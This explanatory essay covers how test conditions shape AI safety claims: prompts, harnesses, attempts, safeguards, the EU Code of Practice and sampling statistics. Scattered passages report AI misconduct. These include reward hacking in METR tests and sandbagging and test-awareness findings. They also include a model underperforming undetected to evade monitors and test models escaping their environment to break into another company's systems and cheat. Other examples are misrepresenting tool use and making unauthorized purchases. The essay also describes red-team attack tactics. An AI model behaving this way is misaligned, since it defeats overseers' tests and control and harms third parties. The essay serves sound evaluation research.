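# Choosing the prompting conditions for safety claims about AI models

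## The settings behind a safety result

Companies that build large language models test them for danger before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own tests. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, how often it goes along with harmful requests, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Readers usually see the result as a percentage. The testers first wrote a prompt, decided how long the model could work and how many tries it had, and switched protections on or off. These choices are the conditions of the test, meaning everything besides the model and the task that affects the result. Changing them can change the same model's result, sometimes by a lot.

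Most of these numbers appear in a system card (also called a model card), the report of test results and safety judgements that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) lists regulators, other developers, researchers, journalists and users among the readers of such cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares one card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how open and checkable the reporting was. Most readers can't rerun the tests, some of which used unreleased versions of a model, so they depend on what the card discloses.

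System cards also have legal weight. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a California act that requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so claiming more than a test supports may create legal as well as scientific problems.

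### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can exploit security flaws. In one test question, the model is given the source code of a small file server and must provide an input that makes the server return a secret file.

Before the model reads any of this, it may have read a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's messages. Consumer apps normally have one, but a programmer who calls the model directly may send none. Anthropic reports some of its safety tests both with and without its app's system prompt, because the model handles harmful requests better with it. The tester may then add demonstrations (also called few-shot examples), which are worked examples placed in the prompt before the real question. Two solved exploits for other programs would show the model what form of answer the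 tester expects, and might also teach it something about the task.

The wording of a request can also change the result. "Break into this server" and "I maintain this server, please check it" ask for much the same work, but a model may answer one and decline the other. The tester also picks a format, such as free text or multiple choice, and the format can change unintentionally. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes tests of bias, truthfulness and similar properties in which software split each question among several calls to the model. Only 0–4% of those calls included the markers for the answer options, so nearly all of them contained something other than the original multiple-choice question.

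To write an answer, the model computes a score at each step for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Sampling settings control how random the draw is. The best known is temperature. The software divides the scores by it, so a low temperature widens the gap between the likeliest token and the rest. The manual for Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a range from 0 to 2 and describes 0.2 as focused and 0.8 as more random. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the likeliest tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability.

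Some newer models no longer support these controls. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and top-p without returning an error. A tester could therefore report "temperature 0" in good faith when the setting had no effect. Users of that model can instead adjust reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

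For the file server, the harness probably matters more than any of this. A harness, or scaffold in some sources, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. With one, the model can run the server, send it an input, look at the crash and try again, instead of only reading the code and writing down a guess. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, warns that a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one.

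All this work counts against a token budget, which limits how much text, measured in word pieces, a model may read and write on one task. Testers also set time limits. Anthropic ran ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities, with a two-hour limit and a six-hour limit and reported the results for both.

The tester also decides how many attempts to allow. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves the file server task 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Both figures describe the same model, so readers need to know k to interpret the result.

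The file-server task has so far involved no safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitors and account checks that limit misuse. Refusal training is part of the model itself, while the other protections operate around it. Any of them might end the task early, and recording that as "failed" would show little about the model's skill. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure ability separately from willingness. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for many of its biology tests and found that even this version occasionally refused.

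The last setting is the scoring rule, which determines whether a crash counts as a success or only getting the secret file does. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave each trial 0 for no progress, 0.5 for gaining control of the values the processor was working on, and 1 for a full exploit. Its model Claude Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of trials and earned at least half credit in 87.2%, so either figure could accurately be reported as the success rate for the same trials, depending on what counts as success.

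Testers can change most of these settings without changing the questions. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* lists options for anyone running an existing test, including the solver (roughly, the harness), the scorer, the number of repeats, and the limits on messages, tokens and time. Testers can also get settings wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original run.

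### Ability, safeguards and tendency

Some tests try to measure what a model can do. Elicitation means drawing out an ability or behaviour during a test, and under-elicitation means failing to bring out something the model could do. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model. The reviewers gave it half marks on this point because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of the people it was worried about.

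Other tests check whether the safeguards hold. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, at a stated number of attempts. OpenAI reports one such test in terms of the defender's success, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts allowed.

Propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can. A model might be able to write the file-server exploit but never do so unless asked. Methods for testing propensity are less settled. OpenAI's guide for outside testers covers claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models, and a footnote leaves propensity for later work. According to the guide, the difficulty is that a harness built for longer tasks may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

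A score of zero on the file server task could mean that the model lacks the skill, that a filter blocked the request, or that the model could have done the task but refused. OpenAI therefore asks testers to report how many of their results were affected by refusals.

### Three standards for choosing conditions

The typical-user standard means testing under the conditions ordinary users meet, to estimate how often a behavior occurs. The test should use the released product with its normal system prompt and safeguards, and requests like those people really send. Using real conversations is not enough, because the sample can still be unrepresentative. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases from real use for one set of GPT-6 Astra safety tests, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

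Under the best-effort standard, the tester estimates the most a model can do by using the strongest setup a capable user could build. The tester builds a good harness, allows a large budget and many attempts, and often uses the helpful-only model so that refusals do not hide ability.

Under the adversarial standard, the safeguards stay on while someone tries to defeat them within a stated budget. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which attacked the model's protections against hacking for roughly 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. Both figures are part of the result because a longer or better-funded attack might have ended differently.

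An invented example shows how far apart the standards can land. Take one model and 100 hacking tasks like the file server. The developer could truthfully write any of these sentences:

- In a random sample of 10,000 conversations in the public app, the model wrote a working exploit in two.
- With refusal training removed, a purpose-built harness and ten attempts at each task, the model solved 70 of the 100 tasks at least once.
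- With all safeguards on, professional attackers who had 40 hours obtained working exploits for four of the 100 tasks.

A company that wants to reassure people will be tempted to quote the first sentence, and a critic will be tempted to quote the second. Both sentences are true, but shortening them to "the model is safe" or "the model can hack" can mislead readers because it leaves out the conditions. The standard a tester should use depends on the claim.

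### Why a success proves more than a failure

Saying that a model can do something means that it does it under some conditions, so one genuine success is enough to prove the claim. Saying that it cannot is a claim about all conditions, including harnesses that nobody has built yet. A tester can try only a few, so repeated failures show only that the model did not do it under the conditions tested.

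Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the memory reserved for it) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% was far below what it could do.

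Even under fixed conditions, repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't succeed. Suppose the model fails all 100 attempts at the file server. A true success rate of 3% per attempt would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the tester can't confidently rule it out. At that rate, someone else who made 100 attempts with the same setup would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

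Failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability can still be useful evidence. When the worry is misuse, testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it can do. If a skilled team with a helpful-only model and the freedom to fine-tune it fails, that is decent evidence that an amateur without those advantages will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current testing is thorough enough, and they think a state with large resources might outdo the testers. They do not extend the argument to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

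Successes need checking too. When the research group METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, where the model had exploited a shortcut in the test to score. With those successes excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The same asymmetry applies to safeguards. One successful attack shows that an attacker can break them, while 74 hours without one show only that one team did not. Propensity is a little different, because a random sample of ordinary conversations can support an estimate of how often something happens, whether the rate is high or low, as long as the claim is limited to that kind of conversation. The problem returns when the claim extends to other settings. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a note to the model's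 card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Failures also call for caution because a model may behave differently when it is tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may lead it to behave better than it would elsewhere. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The testing group Apollo Research looked for both in GPT-5.5 by letting the model understand that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the ability. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which counts against sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples.

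Testers can search test transcripts for sandbagging. Anthropic had a model grade 800 transcripts from its biology and hacking tests for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. It is uncertain how reassuring this is, because the search may have missed sandbagging that was there. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on tests without being detected.

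## Deciding which standard a claim needs

Every safety claim covers some set of conditions, even when it doesn't state them. A developer who writes that a model "does not help hackers" could mean that it rarely helps them in daily use, that nobody could get it to help, or that its filters would stop people who tried. Each meaning needs a different test, and a little notation makes the differences exact.

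### Averages and maximums

Let c be one particular set of conditions, such as a given system prompt, harness and budget, and let r(c) be the rate at which some outcome happens under them. The three standards then become:

- Typical-user claim: T = Σ w(c) × r(c), where w(c) is the share of real use that happens under conditions c. This is an average over real use.
- Best-effort claim: B(e) = the highest r(c) among all setups that someone could build with effort e.
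- Adversarial claim: A(b) = the highest r(c) among all attacks that fit within budget b, with safeguards on.

A tester can count effort and budget in working hours, money, computing or attempts, but the claim has to name the amount.

In a hypothetical example, the outcome being measured is whether a model writes a working exploit for a software flaw. General chat makes up 95% of ordinary sessions, and the model never writes an exploit in these. Another 4.9% are programming help, where it writes one in 0.02% of sessions. The last 0.1% come from security professionals, who get one in 5% of sessions. The average rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.049 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00006, or about six sessions in 100,000. At ten million sessions a day, the model would still write about 600 exploits a day, most of them for security professionals.

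For the best-effort claim, a team tests the helpful-only version of the model on a fixed set of 200 known flaws. With a plain prompt, the model exploits 8% of them. A harness with debugging tools raises this to 35%, and fine-tuning plus a larger token budget raises it to 62%. The team spent six weeks on this work, so it can report that B(six weeks) is at least 62%.

To test the adversarial claim, hired attackers spend 80 hours trying to get exploits for the same 200 flaws out of the public product. Direct requests work for 0.5% of the flaws, posing as the software's maintainers works for 3%, and splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts works for 9%. A(80 hours) is therefore at least 9%.

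Both maximums are stated as "at least" a given value because a search can miss a better setup or attack. The average needs no search, and a larger random sample of sessions makes the estimate more precise.

T can also change while the model stays the same. If security professionals grow from 0.1% to 0.3% of sessions, T rises from 0.006% to 0.016%. A low T also does not limit B, because a setup that accounts for one session in a million adds at most one millionth to T, even if the model writes an exploit every time.

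A developer can check the two maximums against each other. Safeguards should only hinder an attacker, so for the same tasks and effort, A should not exceed B. If the best-effort team reported 5% and the attackers 9%, the best-effort team would have missed something. If B really is low, there is little for the safeguards to prevent, and the developer can base its safety claim on the model's inability.

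### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 guide for outside testers also starts from the claim. It describes three kinds of claim and the harness and evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the system can do a type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance | The strongest credible setup, with tools and a budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
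| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | Identical tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen in advance | The shared setup, the cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards are sufficient against a given attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for the relevant adversary | The behavior tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy and harness, and the effort allowed |

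Strong elicitation corresponds to B(e) and safeguard robustness to A(b). The words "credible" and "reasonably" keep the maximum from being unlimited. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants the score described as performance at that budget, not as a ceiling.

A controlled comparison is a different kind of claim. It compares r(c) for two models under the same c, and is little guide to the most that either model could do. The ranking can reverse when each model has a harness tuned to it. Suppose model A solves 30% of tasks in a standard harness and model B solves 25%, but A reaches 40% and B reaches 60% with tuned harnesses. Then "A is more capable than B" is true in the standard harness but false for a determined user. OpenAI permits comparisons between separately tuned systems if the tester labels them as such.

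OpenAI cites METR's testing as an example of a well-chosen fixed setup. METR uses the same task suite, scoring method and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it enlarged the suite and switched testing software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers would not mistake the effects of the new setup for new abilities.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't automatically make a comparison fair, though. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, advises holding the scoring constant in every comparison but matching prompts and settings only as closely as the purpose of the comparison requires.

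Neither guide fully covers the typical-user claim. OpenAI leaves propensity unresolved, and the international network excludes both propensity tests and safeguard tests from its scope. The network does ask testers who measure typical performance to check that their results match how the model performs in practice. But someone who wants to claim that a model rarely deceives its users still has to choose most of the test conditions without guidance from either.

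A claim about propensity can describe a model's average behavior or its worst behavior. "The model rarely deceives users" describes the average over real use, while "Nothing it is likely to meet in use will make it deceive anyone" describes the worst case under the same conditions and is a much stronger claim. A single unusual kind of request could make the stronger claim false while the weaker one remains true.

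### What people can extract and what inputs can unlock

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two maximums that testers easily confuse. Redwood, a group that works on the risks of AI systems acting against their developers, treats a capability test as a way to get an upper bound on harm in a particular deployment. The developer picks a measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real one, gets the best performance it can from the model, and extrapolates from that result to the deployment.

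Human-bounding elicitation, as Redwood calls it, puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building a harness for it or fine-tuning it. A red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the people the developer is worried about. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if something it encounters in deployment unlocks behavior that the test did not, even if nobody is attacking it. For this, the developer needs a stand-in for the model itself that is at least as dangerous as the real model could turn out to be.

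The human bound is easier to judge because it depends on labor and skill. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and outclass all the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing.

The comparison fails when the situation keeps changing. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can apply new fine-tuning methods and harnesses to the model for years, and no red team can stand in for the whole research community. Redwood proposes forecasting these improvements or repeating the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests helps most while the weights stay on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still restrict the model if the results get worse.

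The bound on what inputs might unlock can fail in more ways. The easy method is to prompt a helpful-only model. Training a model to be helpful on everything, including some dangerous tasks, should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up throughout training. It may not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tests. Redwood thought that models at the time could not sandbag so selectively, in which case prompting would be enough. That assumption looks weak now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when pushed to evade monitoring.

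The more demanding method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, so that training penalizes it for holding back. This works only if the model holds back during training. Redwood imagines a developer who uses five dangerous tasks for training and five for testing, where collusion between models happens to be one of the test tasks. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training never penalizes it for doing so, and the low test score still looks reassuring.

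The training also has to reward the best performance the model is capable of. Human demonstrations can fall short of that, because models don't always work the way people do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one that used its own approach.

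Developers can test the method by training a model to hide a skill and then checking whether fine-tuning recovers it. Redwood considers this useful but limited evidence, because developers can only confirm recovery up to a level of skill they have already seen. They would not notice a model hiding a skill that nobody has observed.

So the two bounds apply to different threats. A red team's failure to extract an exploit is evidence about human misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model with access to a company's code would sabotage that code during ordinary use, when a particular file happened to be in its context.

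### The European rules

European rules turn some of this into commitments. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

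Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. It also sets two minimums.

One requirement is that signatories at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". A company worried about criminal gangs has to test its model at least as well as a gang could. If it is worried about states, it has to match a state's abilities, which is much harder.

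The other minimum is that testing must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent harnesses and tools. Expected use covers products that the company plans or is considering, and products that already use similar models if the company knows about them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. For example, a developer that knows customers run its rivals' models as coding agents, and can't rule out that use of its own model, can't test it only as a chatbot. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission lists this paragraph among the provisions that apply a provider's risk duties to agentic use, where a model acts through tools.

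A test can match the expected use without being a typical-user test. A developer could give the model the right tools and measure the most it can do with them without learning how often anything goes wrong in practice. Appendix 3.2 applies to propensities as well as capabilities, but it has no separate rule on whether to measure an average or a worst case.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking (using crafted prompts to get past a model's refusals) or fine-tuning attacks. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

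The depth of these tests depends on how much the company's decision relies on the protections. A claim that the model can't do something depends mainly on the elicitation under Appendix 3.2, while a claim that filters would stop people from getting the model to do it depends on the tests under Appendix 3.3. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that signatories' final decisions must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for the chance that people get around the protections.

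The wording leaves a lot to judgment. What counts as "state of the art" changes as the field develops, and a company chooses its own risk scenarios, which determine the attackers it has to match. Appendix 3.4 is more concrete. It provides for testers to have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

Outsiders have begun to judge developers' testing against the appendix anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their testing with the appendix. Four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

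### Whether to test the maximum by default

For misuse risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close to recommending that testers always look for a model's maximum performance. Its draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises evaluators to maximize performance through prompts, harnesses, fine-tuning or other means. It also advises them to allow for the gap when they interpret the result if an attacker could put in more effort than they did. OpenAI's guide more bluntly calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

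The reason to test with a strong harness is that an overestimate of what an attacker can do is easier to correct than an underestimate. If a model solves 62% of tasks with an elaborate harness, testers can run it again with a simpler one to see what a weaker attacker would get, but they can't work out the 62% from the 8% it solves with a plain prompt. Harnesses also improve after a model's release, so a setup that looks elaborate during testing may be ordinary a year later.

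One objection to high-budget testing is that a big enough budget can make almost any model look dangerous. OpenAI accepts this and warns that safeguard tests with too much budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. NIST wants developers to consider what attackers are willing and able to do, and how much a model adds to attackers' existing tools.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues for testing models separately for each type of actor. It describes an actor climbing a ladder toward a harmful outcome. Some rungs, such as money, expertise and laboratories, are already in place, and the model adds others. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on whether a novice, an expert, an organization or a state uses it, and a single maximum score hides those differences.

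Cost helps decide which standard a claim needs. If each attempt costs k dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is k/p. At $15 an attempt, a 2% success rate means $750 per exploit, which almost any criminal could afford. At $20,000 an attempt, it means $1 million per exploit, which most individuals couldn't afford but a state could. OpenAI recommends reporting the average cost per success where testers can measure success over repeated attempts. Readers can then compare it with the budget of the attacker they have in mind, and the tester doesn't have to guess one realistic budget for all attackers.

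In the notation above, B(e) is a curve, and much of the dispute comes from people quoting one point on it without saying which. The result of a high-effort test shows what the model can do with that much effort, but it overstates the risk when someone presents it as the likely outcome for an ordinary attacker.

Some worries about realism concern the task rather than the token budget. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what current ones can do. Still, the testers needed a different task to learn more about laboratory work, since cutting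 the written test's token budget would not have made it a better guide.

Which budget is realistic also depends on who supplies the computing. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI was already supplying the computing, so no criminal had to pay for it. When the threat is a model acting on its own inside a well-funded company, a very large budget may be normal.

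The EU Code sets an intermediate standard. Its recitals, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, call for assessments to include the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". That seems about right for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the company can test again when costs fall. The standard is much harder to meet for published weights, because the developer would have to foresee everything people will be able to afford for as long as copies exist. The case for testing as near to the maximum as possible is therefore strongest for published weights.

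Defaulting to maximum elicitation is a mistake for claims about everyday reliability. A hospital can't use a score from the best harness and ten attempts to learn how often its staff will get a wrong answer on the first try. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning testers tune a setup so closely to the test that the score misrepresents what the model can do elsewhere.

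### From a threat to a standard

A tester can reach a standard by settling four things in order.

1. The threat. Write down the harmful outcome in a form that someone could count. If the harm comes from many small failures, such as wrong medical advice, the claim needs an average over real use. If a single success could be a disaster, it needs a maximum.
2. The actor. For ordinary users with no bad intent, stay with the typical-user standard. For people who want to misuse the model, set the effort or budget to match their skill, money and equipment. If the actor is the model itself, the relevant resources are those the deployment gives it, and the test has to cover what inputs might unlock as well as what people might extract.
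3. The access. People who can download the weights can train away the refusals and avoid the developer's filters altogether, so use the best-effort standard and include fine-tuning. If they can reach only the finished product, start with the best-effort standard anyway. When it turns up a dangerous ability, or can't convincingly rule one out, go on to the adversarial standard.
4. The deployment. List the tools, the harness, the safeguards and the expected users, along with any changes already planned. These fix the remaining conditions and show when the claim will need a new test.

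Suppose the developer of the invented model wants to claim that criminals can't use it to write exploits. The outcome is serious, so the average of six sessions in 100,000 can't support the claim. The developer also can't argue that the model is unable to write exploits, because the best-effort result was 62%. If the developer offers the model only through its own product, the claim depends on the safeguards, which attackers got past for 9% of the flaws in 80 hours. If it publishes the weights, the 9% no longer matters and it should report the 62%.

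## Testing behaviour in ordinary use

A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice, or rarely tells users it ran a check that it didn't, needs to measure the average rate of that behaviour in real use. Most of the work is getting a sample that resembles real use.

### Building the sample

The tester first decides whose use the claim covers. Users of the chat app are a narrower population than users of the company's models, which includes programmers who call the model directly and businesses that have built it into their own products. The tester also chooses whether to count failures by reply or by conversation. If failures are independent and each conversation has 20 replies, a failure in 10 of every 100,000 replies affects about one conversation in 500.

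*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI gets test prompts for a model that has no users yet. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, keep everything that came before each message, delete the old reply and have the new model write another. A grader, which is a second language model with instructions for spotting one type of failure, labels the new replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

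Even a random sample of traffic leaves people out. This sample came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, direct calls to the model, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the resulting rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic. If someone switches to a temporary chat before asking about something illegal, that conversation isn't in the sample, even though a safety claim may well be about that kind of use.

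Testers outside the company can't see its traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. With 100,000 of these conversations, forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-100,000 failure. The forecasts were less useful for ranking models, identifying the better of two only 63.9% of the time.

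The rest of the setup should match the released product, including its tools and default settings, because leaving out one piece can change the result a lot. In simulated office work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.0% when the model was given the standard policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Users get that policy by default, so 8.0% is the more relevant number. However, OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, and neither figure is a rate for real offices.

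Tool use is harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra material, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time.

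Finally, the tester weights the results if the sample is uneven. In the invented example from the previous section, general chat made up 95% of sessions, programming help 4.9% and security professionals 0.1%. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain only about ten from security professionals, so a tester might take 4,000 general chats, 4,000 programming sessions and 2,000 security sessions instead. Suppose the model writes exploits in 0, 1 and 100 of these sessions, respectively. The weighted rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.049 × 1/4,000 + 0.001 × 100/2,000 ≈ 0.00006, or about six sessions in 100,000. The raw rate of 101 in 10,000, or about 1%, overstates this by a factor of more than 160.

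### Why hard prompts give no rate

Developers often test a model on real conversations that an earlier model handled badly, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to "challenging requests drawn from production". A hurried reader could take "drawn from production" to mean that the requests were typical.

Suppose an old model fails in 100 of a million conversations, and the developer turns those 100 into a test set. The new model fails on 20 of them. This 20% error rate applies only to the conversations where the old model failed, and a stricter or looser choice of conversations would have produced a different number. Dividing the 20 failures by the full million gives 0.002%, but that isn't the new model's failure rate either, because nobody has tested it on the other 999,900 conversations. If it fails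 in 150 of those, it fails 170 times per million against the old model's 100, even though its test set results would suggest that it had fixed 80% of the problem.

Tests with hard prompts can get the direction of a change wrong. Williams and colleagues looked at types of disallowed content whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In this small set of 13 cases, OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as many as expected by chance, while replaying a random sample of traffic did so in 12.

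The selection of prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI says it expects older models to score low on one of its jailbreak tests because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Hard prompts are still better than a random sample for finding and fixing a known type of failure, because a random sample would contain hardly any examples of it.

Replaying traffic does not always predict failure rates well. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the real rate than simply assuming no change for only 11 of 20 types of failure, though among the types whose rates had changed substantially, it was closer for 8 of 11. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors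 to differences between the test software and the live product, which OpenAI should be able to reduce. Until it does, a developer who publishes such a forecast should also publish the errors of past forecasts.

### What zero failures leaves open

A random sample also has to be large. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 10,000 clean samples:

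(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The bound is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than 100 failures a day, the developer needs a bound of one in a million, which takes three million samples with no failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the replay method, says that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

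OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitor never assigned the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the rate of such ratings is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. This is useful to know about a company's internal coding work, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

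Uneven sampling raises the upper bound on the overall rate. In the weighted example above, the 4,000 general chats contained no exploits, which gives an upper bound of 0.075% for the exploit rate in general chat. General chat is 95% of use, so that group alone could bring the overall rate to 0.07%, more than ten times the estimate of 0.006%. The tester concentrated on security professionals, who account for only 0.1% of sessions, and so learned rather little about the rest.

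The calculation also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound for 10,000 clean samples rises to 3/(0.6 × 10,000) = 0.05%, or 50,000 failures a day. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms in a sample of 10,000, while a real failure rate of six in 100,000 would produce fewer than one failure on average. For failures this rare, people have to read the flagged conversations before anyone reports a rate.

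### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Millions of samples are expensive, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small set of prompts. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time. A tester can estimate the chance that a prompt produces a failure by sampling many replies to it or reading the probabilities directly from the model. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A thousand prompts that produced no failures may still include one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the pattern among the riskiest prompts gives some indication of how likely failures are in a larger set.

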